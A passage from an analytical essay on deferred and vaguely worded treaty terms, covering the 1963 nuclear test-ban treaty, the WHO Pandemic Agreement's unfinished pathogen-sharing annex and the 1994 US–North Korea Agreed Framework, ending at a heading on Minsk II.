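The Soviet Union is a much clearer case of displacement, in which a restricted activity moves into a form that the rule does not cover. It carried out only two underground tests before 1964, then averaged about 18 a year until 1990. From 1955 to 1958 it had averaged about 16 tests a year, all in the open air or under water. The treaty seems to have cut Soviet testing sharply only when compared with 1961 and 1962, exceptional years in which both superpowers were catching up after a three-year moratorium.

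The American figures do not quite rule out the treaty as a cause of the move underground either, because American officials had seen a partial ban coming. In October 1961 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, told Kennedy that costly underground tests would continue in order to improve the technique in case governments agreed to an atmospheric ban. Kennedy also preferred underground tests because he was worried about foreign opinion. He resumed them in September 1961 but held off atmospheric tests until the following April. Some of the American move underground was probably preparation for the kind of treaty the three governments signed in 1963.

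### The gains and the price

By the end of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had set off 436 nuclear explosions in the open air or under water, and they have set off none there since. The benefit to health is hard to measure but was probably large. A 2001 study by two American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone.

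Kennedy had to pay for this at home. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were still arguing for an energetic test programme "in all environments", and their opposition would have sunk the treaty in the Senate. A week after the signing they agreed to support it on four conditions:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- well-supported weapons laboratories
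- readiness to resume atmospheric tests
- better means of monitoring foreign tests

A year before the treaty, McNamara advised Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the United States go on testing underground without having to worry about Soviet cheating. The American government later promised its own military that it would use this loophole, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy adviser who had been in Moscow, called the conditions promised to the military a high price. Readiness alone, which meant maintaining ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff, cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993.

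Kimball and Boese also fault the 1963 treaty for weakening public pressure for a complete ban. This is plausible, and the comprehensive treaty did take another 33 years. But the delay does not prove it, since the governments that failed to agree on inspections in 1963 still had the same reasons to disagree afterwards.

France and China never joined. Kennedy hinted to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the United States might help France avoid the need for the tests the treaty banned. De Gaulle replied that conditional help was incompatible with sovereignty. China saw the treaty as an attempt by the nuclear powers to shut it out, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. After 1963, France carried out 46 atmospheric tests and China carried out 23.

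France and China, which had not signed the treaty, eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice and sent naval vessels to the test area, and in 1974 France announced that its future tests would be underground. China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. Within 17 years of the treaty, every nuclear power was following its terms, whether or not it had signed.

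### Attempts to close the gap

Governments negotiated over underground testing several times after 1963, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but that treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had negotiated stronger verification. Talks on a complete ban made substantial progress between 1977 and 1980, but failed because the Pentagon, the Energy Department and Congress opposed it and because U.S.-Soviet relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

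In August 1988 six non-aligned states asked for a conference to turn the 1963 treaty itself into a complete ban. The conference met in January 1991 but decided nothing, because the declared nuclear powers opposed the change. The treaty had by then been in force for 27 years, so lack of time does not explain the failure.

Testing declined for other reasons. Protests in Kazakhstan forced the Soviet government to close its main test site in August 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium that October, and Congress imposed a US moratorium in 1992. Countries then negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996. These talks also failed to produce consensus in the Geneva disarmament conference, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). President Clinton signed the new treaty with the pen Kennedy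 had used for the 1963 treaty. The Senate rejected the new treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

The comprehensive treaty is better than its predecessor on most measures of quality. It bans underground tests and has a worldwide monitoring system, which is already running. It also provides for short-notice on-site inspections, which Khrushchev refused, but these can begin only when the treaty enters into force. The limited treaty entered into force in a little over two months, while the comprehensive one still has not after 30 years. It had 179 ratifications by July 2026, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), a notice from the CTBTO, which runs the monitoring system. However, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 and is now one of the nine states preventing the treaty from entering into force.

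The old argument about small underground tests has come back. On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that he gave the order to a department that does not test nuclear weapons, and that later statements by senior officials did not make clear whether he meant explosions or missile flight tests. In early 2026 the US government accused China of a very low-yield explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the monitoring data on that event as inconclusive and notes that nobody can order an inspection to find out. Russia and China deny testing, and in September 2026 a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Russia was still observing its moratorium.

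On 30 September 2026 American scientists set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect low-yield tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) reports that they were imitating a decoupled explosion, the way of hiding a test that worried Eisenhower's advisers in 1959. A week later *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites.

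### What haste explains

The Moscow talks took only ten days, but the treaty was not hasty, because the main offer was four years old and the draft nearly a year old. The gap also meets every criterion for disagreement in the attribution test. Both sides had recorded opposing positions long before the crisis, and the nuclear powers resisted the later attempt to amend the text.

It is harder to say whether more months would have helped. In early 1963 Kennedy would have accepted five inspections and Khrushchev offered three, a gap that further talks might have closed. It had already narrowed, because by 1962 better seismic research had exposed the mistake about Soviet earthquakes and the United States had lowered its demand from 20 inspections to between eight and ten. But the Soviet government took the same research as proof that inspections were unnecessary. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer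 by July, and any compromise still had to get past the Joint Chiefs and the Senate. Burr and Montford doubt that agreement on a number would have been enough. Waiting was also risky, since Kennedy died four months after the talks ended and Khrushchev lost power in October 1964.

The speed of the negotiations did some damage, mostly to relations with allies. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained bitterly that the Americans had not consulted him and feared that the treaty might imply recognition of East Germany. A longer negotiation would have left time to consult him.

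Haste may also have kept the negotiators from limiting underground tests, which they could have done without banning them. In 1960 the two sides had come close to a treaty prohibiting the larger tests, which instruments could identify from a distance. Harold Brown, an American scientific adviser, had suggested a ceiling of 100 to 150 kilotons in December 1959. Six days before the Moscow talks, Kennedy's advisers briefly discussed a yearly quota of underground tests, but they then let Harriman settle for a treaty that didn't restrict underground tests beyond the rule about debris. The Joint Chiefs would have fought a tight limit, but both governments could accept the 150-kiloton ceiling agreed in 1974. Of the provisions missing from the 1963 treaty, such a ceiling had the best chance of being added if the talks had lasted a few more months.

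## Postponing the hard part: the WHO Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. The test-ban negotiators of 1963 had dropped the question they could not settle, but the WHO's members kept theirs in the treaty as a principle and left the terms to an annex that they would negotiate later. They have not finished the annex, and no state can sign the treaty until they do.

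### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The annex covers a trade between countries that find dangerous pathogens and countries whose companies make medicines. When a new virus appears, researchers elsewhere need samples of it and its genetic sequence to develop tests, vaccines and treatments. Poorer countries shared these quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic but were among the last to get vaccines. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, report that at one point in 2021 high-income countries had given 133 doses per 100 people, while low-income countries had given four. Developing countries now want a guaranteed share of the products in return for sharing quickly.

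Article 12 of the Agreement, in the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), creates a system for this trade. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would donate at least 5 million and reserve about 5 million more for WHO to buy. WHO would distribute the doses according to risk and need.

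The 20% in Article 12 is a target, nobody has defined "affordable", and a footnote leaves the meaning of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. The article does not itself oblige any company to take part.

### How the annex came to be postponed

In December 2021 a special session of the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, a year before the negotiators were due to finish. They missed the May 2024 deadline, and the Assembly gave them up to another year.

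When talks resumed in February 2025, the unsettled articles included pathogen sharing, prevention, supply chains and the transfer of manufacturing know-how. The United States no longer took part because the Trump administration had announced its withdrawal from WHO. According to Greenup and colleagues, some observers thought the American absence and cuts in health funding made the remaining delegations more constructive. If so, fear for international health institutions drove the final push as much as memories of the pandemic did.

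The last scheduled week of negotiations, in April 2025, ran into the early hours every night, and the final sitting lasted more than 24 hours. The delegations agreed on the outline of Article 12 but disagreed about whether governments could compel companies to share know-how. They resolved this with a footnote defining "as mutually agreed" as "willingly undertaken", and finished on 16 April. At the Assembly, Slovakia forced a vote in committee, which approved the treaty by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day.

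Negotiators often defer terms. They may defer a technical point because specialists can settle it later and nothing else depends on it, or a disputed point because insisting on it would prevent any agreement. The Pandemic Agreement contains examples of both. In the table, the Conference of the Parties is the body that will run the treaty once it is in force.

| Deferred term | Who decides | Does signature wait for it? |
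|---|---|---|
| Rules for sharing pathogens and benefits | World Health Assembly, after a working group negotiates them | Yes |
| Structure of a global supply network | Conference of the Parties, at its first meeting | No |
| Mechanism to help parties carry out the treaty | Conference of the Parties, at its second meeting | No |
| Content and frequency of national reports | Conference of the Parties | No |

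### What waits on the annex

Under Article 31, states can sign the Agreement only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. They can then ratify it, and it enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. Greenup and colleagues expect ratification alone to take years. In the resolution adopting the treaty (WHO 2025), the Assembly urges states to follow it voluntarily if a pandemic emergency comes before it enters into force.

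The Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this arrangement "an uncommon feature in international law". Governments could have opened the treaty for signature in 2025 and added the annex later, but that would have suited rich countries better than poor ones. Developed countries had pressed for strong duties to prevent outbreaks, while many developing countries worried about the cost, and both sides seem to have used prevention and pathogen sharing as bargaining chips. If the treaty could enter into force without the annex, developing countries would be bound by the prevention duties while the promised vaccines were agreed only in principle. Article 12 contains a similar safeguard, requiring all parts of the sharing system to start at the same time.

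The drawback of postponement is that one dispute can hold up 35 articles. Gian Luca Burci, an international lawyer writing in the 2025 *Snapshot*, warned that the treaty should not be "held hostage" indefinitely. Cullinan (2026) reports in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* that the European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament in September 2026 that this had happened.

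### The dispute in 2026

The working group on the annex had until May 2026 and missed that deadline too. The Assembly extended the talks to May 2027 and allowed for a special session in 2026 if the negotiators finished early (WHO 2026). Each side blamed the other. In *WHA79*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) blamed developed countries for refusing to commit to a binding contract at the moment of access. Zampetti blamed ideology and called the developing countries' approach "transactional".

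In July 2026 each camp proposed a full design, the Africa Group a "federated" model and the European Union a "hybrid" one. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, an issue of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's Geneva Telegram, finds that the two have more in common than the dispute suggests. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, existing sequence databases that WHO recognises, and binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should stay, how to treat sequences that are already public, and when a user begins to owe something in return. The table draws on Buder and on Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*.

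| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Where data stay | With the country or a regional centre; users run their analysis there and take away only the results | In recognised databases, and also on platforms outside the system |
| Conditions of access | Users register, and manufacturers accept a data agreement and sign a contract with WHO first | Obligations vary with the type of user and with whether there is an emergency |
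| Main criticism | Could slow research | Could let companies use data without owing anything |

The Africa Group responds to the complaint about speed by citing a European genomic data project that works in a similar way across 22 countries and, according to the group, answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. The EU's supporters respond to the complaint about free-riding by saying that countries have a choice. The proposal, *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), lets the country that provides the data choose how others may use them, so no country has to share openly.

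In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries submitted model contracts that would make access to pathogens conditional on enforceable obligations. They also want manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license pandemic products to other producers. Algeria wants the obligations to cover products derived from shared sequences, so that a company cannot avoid them by altering a sequence it received, according to *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026).

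James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to medicines, thinks both camps are wrong to focus on access to pathogens. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence outside the WHO system, and that nobody can reliably trace which sequence went into which product. He proposes that governments require a company to sign a contract with WHO before it may register or sell a pandemic product. This would be much easier to enforce, because every company needs permission to sell. But the governments with the most valuable markets would have to impose the condition, and they include those now resisting contracts at the point of access.

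**Databases.** With no binding rule in place, scientists shared sequences from two outbreaks in 2026 on different terms. Researchers in Switzerland published a hantavirus sequence on a platform called Pathoplexus without restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers put an Ebola sequence on the same platform with limits on its use. Adam Strobeyko, a legal researcher whose work appears in Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* (2026), takes this as evidence that no single set of rules can govern every database. His view supports something like the hybrid model, but it doesn't address the Africa Group's objection that open data bring the country of origin nothing.

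The draft describes a pathogen with pandemic potential as one that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. By September the negotiators had largely accepted that the system would use both a list of known pathogens and criteria for new ones. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that they still disagreed on whether the definition should be "comprised of" these two groups or merely "including" them. Many developing countries want "comprised of", which would limit the scope to the two groups, because they don't want to owe samples of an open-ended range of microbes. Some developed countries also wanted the system to cover pathogens that could cause a smaller international emergency, but without promising medicines in such an emergency. The negotiators also had not agreed whether a country must notify WHO within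 24 hours of identifying a pathogen or may assess the risk first.

The ninth round ran from 2 to 13 November 2026 and ended without agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, and that the new French co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou, praised the constructive mood. The next rounds are in January, February and March 2027, so the talks will not finish in 2026.

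### Was it worth postponing?

Postponing the annex probably saved the agreement. In April 2025 the delegations could barely agree on know-how, and nine further rounds have not produced terms for pathogen sharing. They also settled some points that would be hard to reopen, such as the 20% target and the rule that sharing pathogens and sharing benefits stand "on an equal footing". Developing countries now use that wording against the hybrid model. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network argues that the model departs from Article 12.

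Critics usually object that the delay weakened developing countries' leverage by moving the hardest trade to a time when rich countries felt less urgency. The objection has some merit. By late April 2026 the United States had signed nearly three dozen bilateral health agreements, under which countries would give it samples and data in exchange for aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, writing in the same series as Strobeyko, borrows a term from trade policy and calls such deals "termites" in the multilateral house. Every government that signs one has less to withhold in Geneva. The rule that signature must wait still gives developing countries some leverage over the prevention duties, but less than it appears to, because from mid-2023 the drafters had softened those duties with phrases such as "subject to the availability of resources".

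But it is not clear that developing countries had much more leverage during the emergency. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend parts of its patent rules during the pandemic. Members did not reach a decision until June 2022. As Ellen 't Hoen writes in the 2025 *Snapshot*, it mostly restated rights that governments already had, and left out treatments and know-how. Fear of a virus makes a rich government want samples, but it also makes that government less willing to part with vaccines. The pandemic made governments willing to have a treaty, but there is little sign that it ever made them willing to accept this exchange of samples for vaccines.

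Some participants think taking more time will produce a better annex. Moon argues that after a year of talks, many delegates understand how laboratories and databases work, which they needed to know before they could agree on anything. Most now accept, for instance, that each genetic sequence can carry a permanent identifier, though they disagree about its purpose. The EU has shown some willingness to share products during emergencies short of a pandemic. Several delegations told the Third World Network in September that, given the stakes, they saw no reason to rush.

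Taking longer has drawbacks here too. A co-chair and two vice-chairs left the working group after the July session, and one of them, Madeleine Heywood of Australia, observed that few people remained from the start. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, told the November session that it did not need "a perfect system for all time", only one that works and that governments can strengthen later. That is sensible advice if the outstanding points are details, but it is less persuasive to a government that doubts it will get another chance to ask for binding contracts.

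### Slowness rather than haste

The negotiators had more than three years and went through many drafts, so the Agreement was not hasty by the standard used here, even though its last week was frantic. The annex seems to be missing because the negotiators disagreed. The same two camps have held much the same positions throughout, and each can argue that leaving the gap in April 2025 was better than accepting the other side's terms.

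The governments gave themselves ten more months for the annex, then another year. The extra time cleared up technical confusion but did not settle who must sign a contract and when, so only a small part of the flaw came from a lack of time, or at least of knowledge. The governments may still reach a deal by May 2027, but the treaty would then need 60 ratifications. Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reports that Helen Clark, who co-chaired an independent review of the pandemic response, stressed this requirement when she lamented the delay.

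The window may instead have closed because the talks were slow. In 2022 or 2023, the United States would still have been taking part and the emergency would still have been under way. But the vote of 124 to none in 2025 suggests that general support had survived, and the patent dispute suggests that an earlier text would have been just as vague about vaccines. With an earlier treaty, states could already have been carrying out the less disputed parts, provided that nobody had made signature depend on the rest.

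In June 2024, the World Health Assembly received no finished treaty, but WHO's members did adopt amendments to the International Health Regulations, WHO's existing binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The amendments introduced a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", along with a committee to oversee the rules and a mechanism to help raise money. Amendments to the Regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time, so these entered into force for most countries on 19 September 2025, without the 60 ratifications that the Pandemic Agreement needs.

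The amendments also left the new committee to write its own terms of reference and those of the financial mechanism, but they could take effect before that was done. They were easier to agree on partly because they asked for less. The mechanism has no fund of its own, and the amendments leave out the trade of samples for vaccines. As a result, WHO can already declare the pandemic emergency that would trigger the 20% rule, but no contract under the Agreement yet obliges a manufacturer to supply any doses.

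## Vague dates and late inspections: the US–North Korea Agreed Framework of 1994

American and North Korean negotiators reached agreement on their hardest points in 1994 partly by wording them loosely, whereas the WHO's members stated openly which terms they were postponing and who would settle them. The Agreed Framework, a short political commitment signed on 21 October 1994, kept North Korea from producing plutonium for eight years. It also gave each side grounds to accuse the other of bad faith, and it collapsed in the winter of 2002–03.

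North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors see its main facilities until 1992. They soon found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than the 80 grams it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two concealed waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, after the United States agreed to high-level talks, but continued to obstruct inspections. In May 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for four to six bombs. The Clinton administration proposed UN sanctions, and the Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb Yongbyon if North Korea began to extract the plutonium. In June the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, offered to freeze the country's nuclear programme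 when former US president Jimmy Carter visited. In *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a briefing for Congress, Niksch (2005) writes that China had reportedly just told Kim it would not veto the first round of sanctions.

### What each side promised

North Korea's reactors ran on natural uranium, some of which turns into plutonium as the reactor operates. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. In 1994 the country had one small working reactor of 5 megawatts, a reprocessing plant, and two much larger reactors under construction, of 50 and 200 megawatts. It agreed to shut down the working reactor and the reprocessing plant and to stop building the other two reactors. In return it would get two light-water reactors, a type less useful for making bomb material, totaling about 2,000 megawatts.

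| Term | Timing in the text | Position in early October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on the reactors and reprocessing plant | Immediate | In place, with IAEA inspectors watching |
| Spent fuel rods | Safe storage first, removal later | In sealed canisters, still in North Korea |
| 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year | Until the first new reactor runs | Deliveries often late |
| Two light-water reactors | "Target date" of 2003 | Foundations begun two months earlier |
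| Full IAEA inspections | After "a significant portion" of the reactor project | Not begun |
| Dismantling of the old facilities | By completion of the new reactors | Not begun |
| Normal relations | Lower trade barriers within three months; no date for embassies | Some sanctions lifted; no liaison offices |

Two specialists cited in Hecker's *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises* (2010) argue that North Korea saw the political promises as the heart of the deal, while Washington saw the deal mainly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The clause on diplomatic relations made full ties depend on progress "on issues of concern to each side". Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, took those issues to include North Korea's missile exports and the troops massed on its southern border, neither of which the framework restricted.

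### Three weak clauses

The framework let North Korea put off full compliance with its IAEA safeguards agreement until "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but required it before key nuclear components were delivered. Gallucci maintained that full compliance included the special inspection North Korea had refused in 1993, but North Korean officials did not mention special inspections when they described their obligations.

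The phrase "a significant portion" did not stay vague for long. In December 1995 North Korea signed a supply agreement with the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium that the United States, South Korea and Japan had set up to provide the reactors. According to Minnich's *The Denuclearization of North Korea* (2002), an annex defines the phrase as completing the turbine building and bringing the reactor building to the point where the main nuclear equipment could be installed.

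The late start of inspections was a bigger problem. The IAEA expected its inspections to take three to four years, and it had needed more than three in South Africa, whose government cooperated. If North Korea waited as long as the text allowed, a half-equipped power station could sit idle for years while the United States kept supplying oil. KEDO therefore asked for inspections to begin early. North Korea refused, and the agreement's wording supported its refusal. James Minnich, a US Army officer and a critic of the deal, thinks North Korea probably also feared that KEDO would have no reason to finish the reactors once inspectors had what they wanted.

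The framework does not mention uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. It does commit North Korea to "consistently take steps" to implement a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced both reprocessing and enrichment. That declaration had been dormant since late 1992 because the Koreas could not agree on inspections.

A secret enrichment programme still broke the rules in at least two ways, so it was not a loophole in the sense used here. It violated both the declaration and North Korea's promise to carry out its safeguards agreement, which required it to report any new nuclear activity. American officials also described a confidential minute that barred new nuclear facilities elsewhere in the country, though North Korea had not acknowledged it by 2005. The weakness was in verification. Inspectors watched the frozen sites, and the IAEA could in principle demand to see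 others, but North Korea had started the crisis by refusing such a demand. When American officials suspected a secret underground site in 1998, they had to offer food aid for a visit, and the team that went in May 1999 found nothing.

*Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* (Quinones, 2006), an account by an American diplomat who worked on the deal, says the target date of 2003 was based on construction starting in 1995 or 1996. Nobody changed the date when the work started late, and the framework gave North Korea no remedy for delay. The framework also had no expiry date, unlike some later nuclear accords, so the two sides had no set time to renegotiate.

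President Clinton offered a partial substitute the day before the signing. In Clinton (1994), *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, he told North Korea's new leader, Kim Jong Il, that he would use "the full powers of my office" to provide the reactors and oil if the arrangements fell through for reasons beyond North Korea's control. This promise was "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". The letter covered failure to complete the project but offered no compensation for delay. North Korea later demanded two conventional power stations and a modernised grid to make up for the delay, but was refused.

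### How it collapsed

Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them regarded the deal as appeasement. Gallucci told Congress that November that South Korea and Japan would pay for it, and members held him to that. The Defense Department had to find $5 million for the first oil shipment. The project to seal the fuel rods in canisters eventually cost less than $30 million, but it was delayed for months by a lack of money. Quinones says North Korea never obstructed it.

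Oil deliveries remained irregular for years. North Korea blamed this for its electricity shortages, a claim Quinones considers groundless. The country's old power stations kept breaking down and could not burn all the oil that arrived, so workers dumped the surplus in pits. But North Korean officials treated the deliveries as a measure of American good faith, and critics in Pyongyang used each delay as evidence against the deal.

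Both sides delayed the reactors. North Korea spent about a year resisting a South Korean design. In September 1996 it landed commandos on the South Korean coast from a submarine, and all joint projects stopped until it apologised. The partners did not agree how to divide the $4.6 billion cost until November 1998, and KEDO signed the main construction contract in December 1999. Niksch reports that American officials admitted off the record that the Clinton administration was in no hurry. By 2002, forecasts for completing the first reactor ranged from 2007 to 2009.

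The end came quickly:

- In early October 2002, the American diplomat James Kelly told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of a secret enrichment programme. The Americans reported that a senior official, Kang Sok-ju, admitted it. North Korea later denied this, and Quinones notes that nobody on the American side had asked for a copy of Kang's prepared statement.
- On 14 November, KEDO suspended the oil shipments.
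- On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities, and by the end of the month it had expelled the inspectors.
- On 10 January 2003, it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of it in 1993.

North Korea then reprocessed the 8,000 rods. KEDO abandoned the reactors in May 2006, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

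### Cheating, non-delivery or a choice in Washington

The simplest explanation is that North Korea cheated. It probably began working with Pakistan on enrichment in the early or mid-1990s, and Hecker calls the evidence for an enrichment programme overwhelming. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) lists other covert work during the freeze, including weapons research and maintenance of a test site. In their account, North Korea sought better relations with Washington while keeping a weapons option.

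Others blame the United States for not delivering what it promised. Quinones argues that a lack of political commitment in Washington and Seoul crippled the framework from the start and eroded North Korea's commitment. The oil was late, the liaison offices never opened and the reactors were years behind. North Korea shared the blame for some of this. In December 1994 its forces shot down an American helicopter that had strayed over the border, and the talks on liaison offices never recovered.

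A third explanation is that officials in the Bush administration wanted to end the deal and used the enrichment evidence to do it. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* quotes John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, who later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". The association argues that Washington could instead have confronted North Korea and demanded that it stop.

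The timing favours the third explanation for why the deal ended when it did. The Clinton administration reportedly learned of the enrichment work in 1998 or 1999. In 2000 Clinton told Congress he could not certify that North Korea was not pursuing it, but he kept the deal going. Late deliveries had also been a problem since 1994 without ending the freeze. The American response changed in 2002, and North Korea restarted its reactor only after the oil stopped.

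That does not make the cheating a pretext, because any American president would have found it hard to keep asking Congress for oil money once the programme was public. The framework also had no procedure for handling a suspected breach, so the obvious sanction was to stop the oil deliveries, and North Korea's obvious reply was to end the freeze. Niksch reports that Bush officials admitted they were surprised by how strongly North Korea reacted.

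### What the freeze achieved

Hecker estimated in 2010 that North Korea could have had a hundred or more nuclear weapons by then if its early-1990s programme had continued unchecked. It actually had enough plutonium for four to eight. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador in Seoul who had helped negotiate the deal, made a similar estimate for 2003.

The estimate of a hundred bombs depends on the two unfinished reactors. Hecker and Serbin put their potential output at about 56 and 220 kilograms of plutonium a year, compared with 6 for the small reactor. At eight kilograms a bomb, the two would have produced enough for more than 30 bombs a year, or about a hundred in three or four years of full operation. It is uncertain whether North Korea could have finished and run them, since its economy was collapsing in the 1990s and it suffered a famine. But even a fraction of that output would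 have exceeded everything it has produced since.

This effect outlasted the agreement. North Korea never completed the two large reactors, even after 2003, and corrosion during the freeze left its fuel factory only partly usable. The framework operated for eight years and the parties obeyed it unevenly, but its main effect on plutonium has lasted more than three decades.

Critics object that, despite the freeze, the rods stayed in North Korea, which could turn them into bomb material within months of expelling the inspectors. American negotiators had wanted the rods sent abroad promptly but gave this up during the talks. Critics also object that the framework postponed finding out how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1994. The CIA thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

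Minnich also objects to the reactors. He cites a Lawrence Livermore laboratory estimate that light-water reactors of this kind would produce more than 300 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in their first 15 months. He also argues that they could not have run safely, because no single reactor should supply more than 10 to 20% of a grid's power and North Korea's total generating capacity was about 1,700 megawatts. The grid objection is strong, since each reactor would have added 1,000 megawatts. The plutonium objection is weaker, because North Korea would have had to divert the fuel under inspection, and according to Hecker and Serbin the Clinton administration expected the United States to control the reactors' operation and fuel supply. KEDO never finished a reactor, so neither objection was tested.

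North Korea's present arsenal shows how much the enrichment route came to matter. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the country may have assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) reports that the South Korean defence minister gave a range of 80 to 120 in August, a day after President Trump put the number at 57. SIPRI puts North Korea's separated plutonium at about 40 kilograms, enough for five to seven bombs at six to eight kilograms each, so most of the other warheads must depend on enriched uranium.

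The 1994 wording is not to blame for all of this. Hecker and Serbin say the enrichment programme was "nascent" in 2000, and North Korea expanded it greatly after the framework ended. In early 2010 Hecker still believed that North Korea had never enriched uranium on an industrial scale, but that November his hosts at Yongbyon showed him a modern centrifuge plant.

### Which clauses were deliberate

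The talks were not very hasty. They ran for 16 months, from June 1993 to October 1994, though the last stage took only the four months after Carter's visit. A North Korean negotiator had proposed giving up the nuclear programme in exchange for light-water reactors in July 1993, and the Soviet Union had promised North Korea similar reactors in 1985. Much less preparation had gone into paying for the deal and building the reactors.

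The delay in inspections was deliberate. The demand for a special inspection had caused the crisis, so the delay reflects a disagreement that both sides had openly stated. Hecker and Serbin conclude that Gallucci could not have got better terms, and that the Americans put the plutonium risk first and thought they could manage the others. More months of talks would probably not have changed North Korea's position, and it could have begun reprocessing the rods in the meantime. Accepting inspections several years late was reasonable compared with that risk or with bombing Yongbyon.

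The indirect treatment of enrichment is harder to classify. The same ranking of risks explains why the Americans did not use bargaining power on it. But North Korea had already renounced enrichment in 1992, so it might have accepted one sentence repeating the promise to the United States. This is the easiest improvement a more careful draft might have made. It would have made the 2002 accusation simpler to state but would not have helped anyone find a hidden centrifuge.

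The target date looks most like a product of haste. When the two sides chose 2003, they had not agreed on the type of reactor, KEDO did not exist, and the partners had not divided the cost. Hecker writes that the legal arrangements proved much more complex than anyone had expected. KEDO and North Korea needed another 14 months to agree on a supply contract, and then had to negotiate 14 protocols. They had finished five at the time of the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. With a few more months to work on financing and engineering, the two sides would probably have set a later, more realistic date.

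The agreement's lack of a remedy for delay had a different cause. Clinton could not bind Congress, and more time would have weakened his position, because a deal signed after the November election would have faced a hostile Congress from the start.

Loose wording helped the two governments reach agreement because each could describe the same clause to its own officials as it wished. The risk was that one side would do its part and then discover that the other read the agreement differently. KEDO and North Korea reduced this risk for "a significant portion" by agreeing on what the phrase meant before it mattered. But North Korea froze its reactors at once and waited years for normal relations, while the United States thought it was still waiting for progress on missiles.

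### Minsk II

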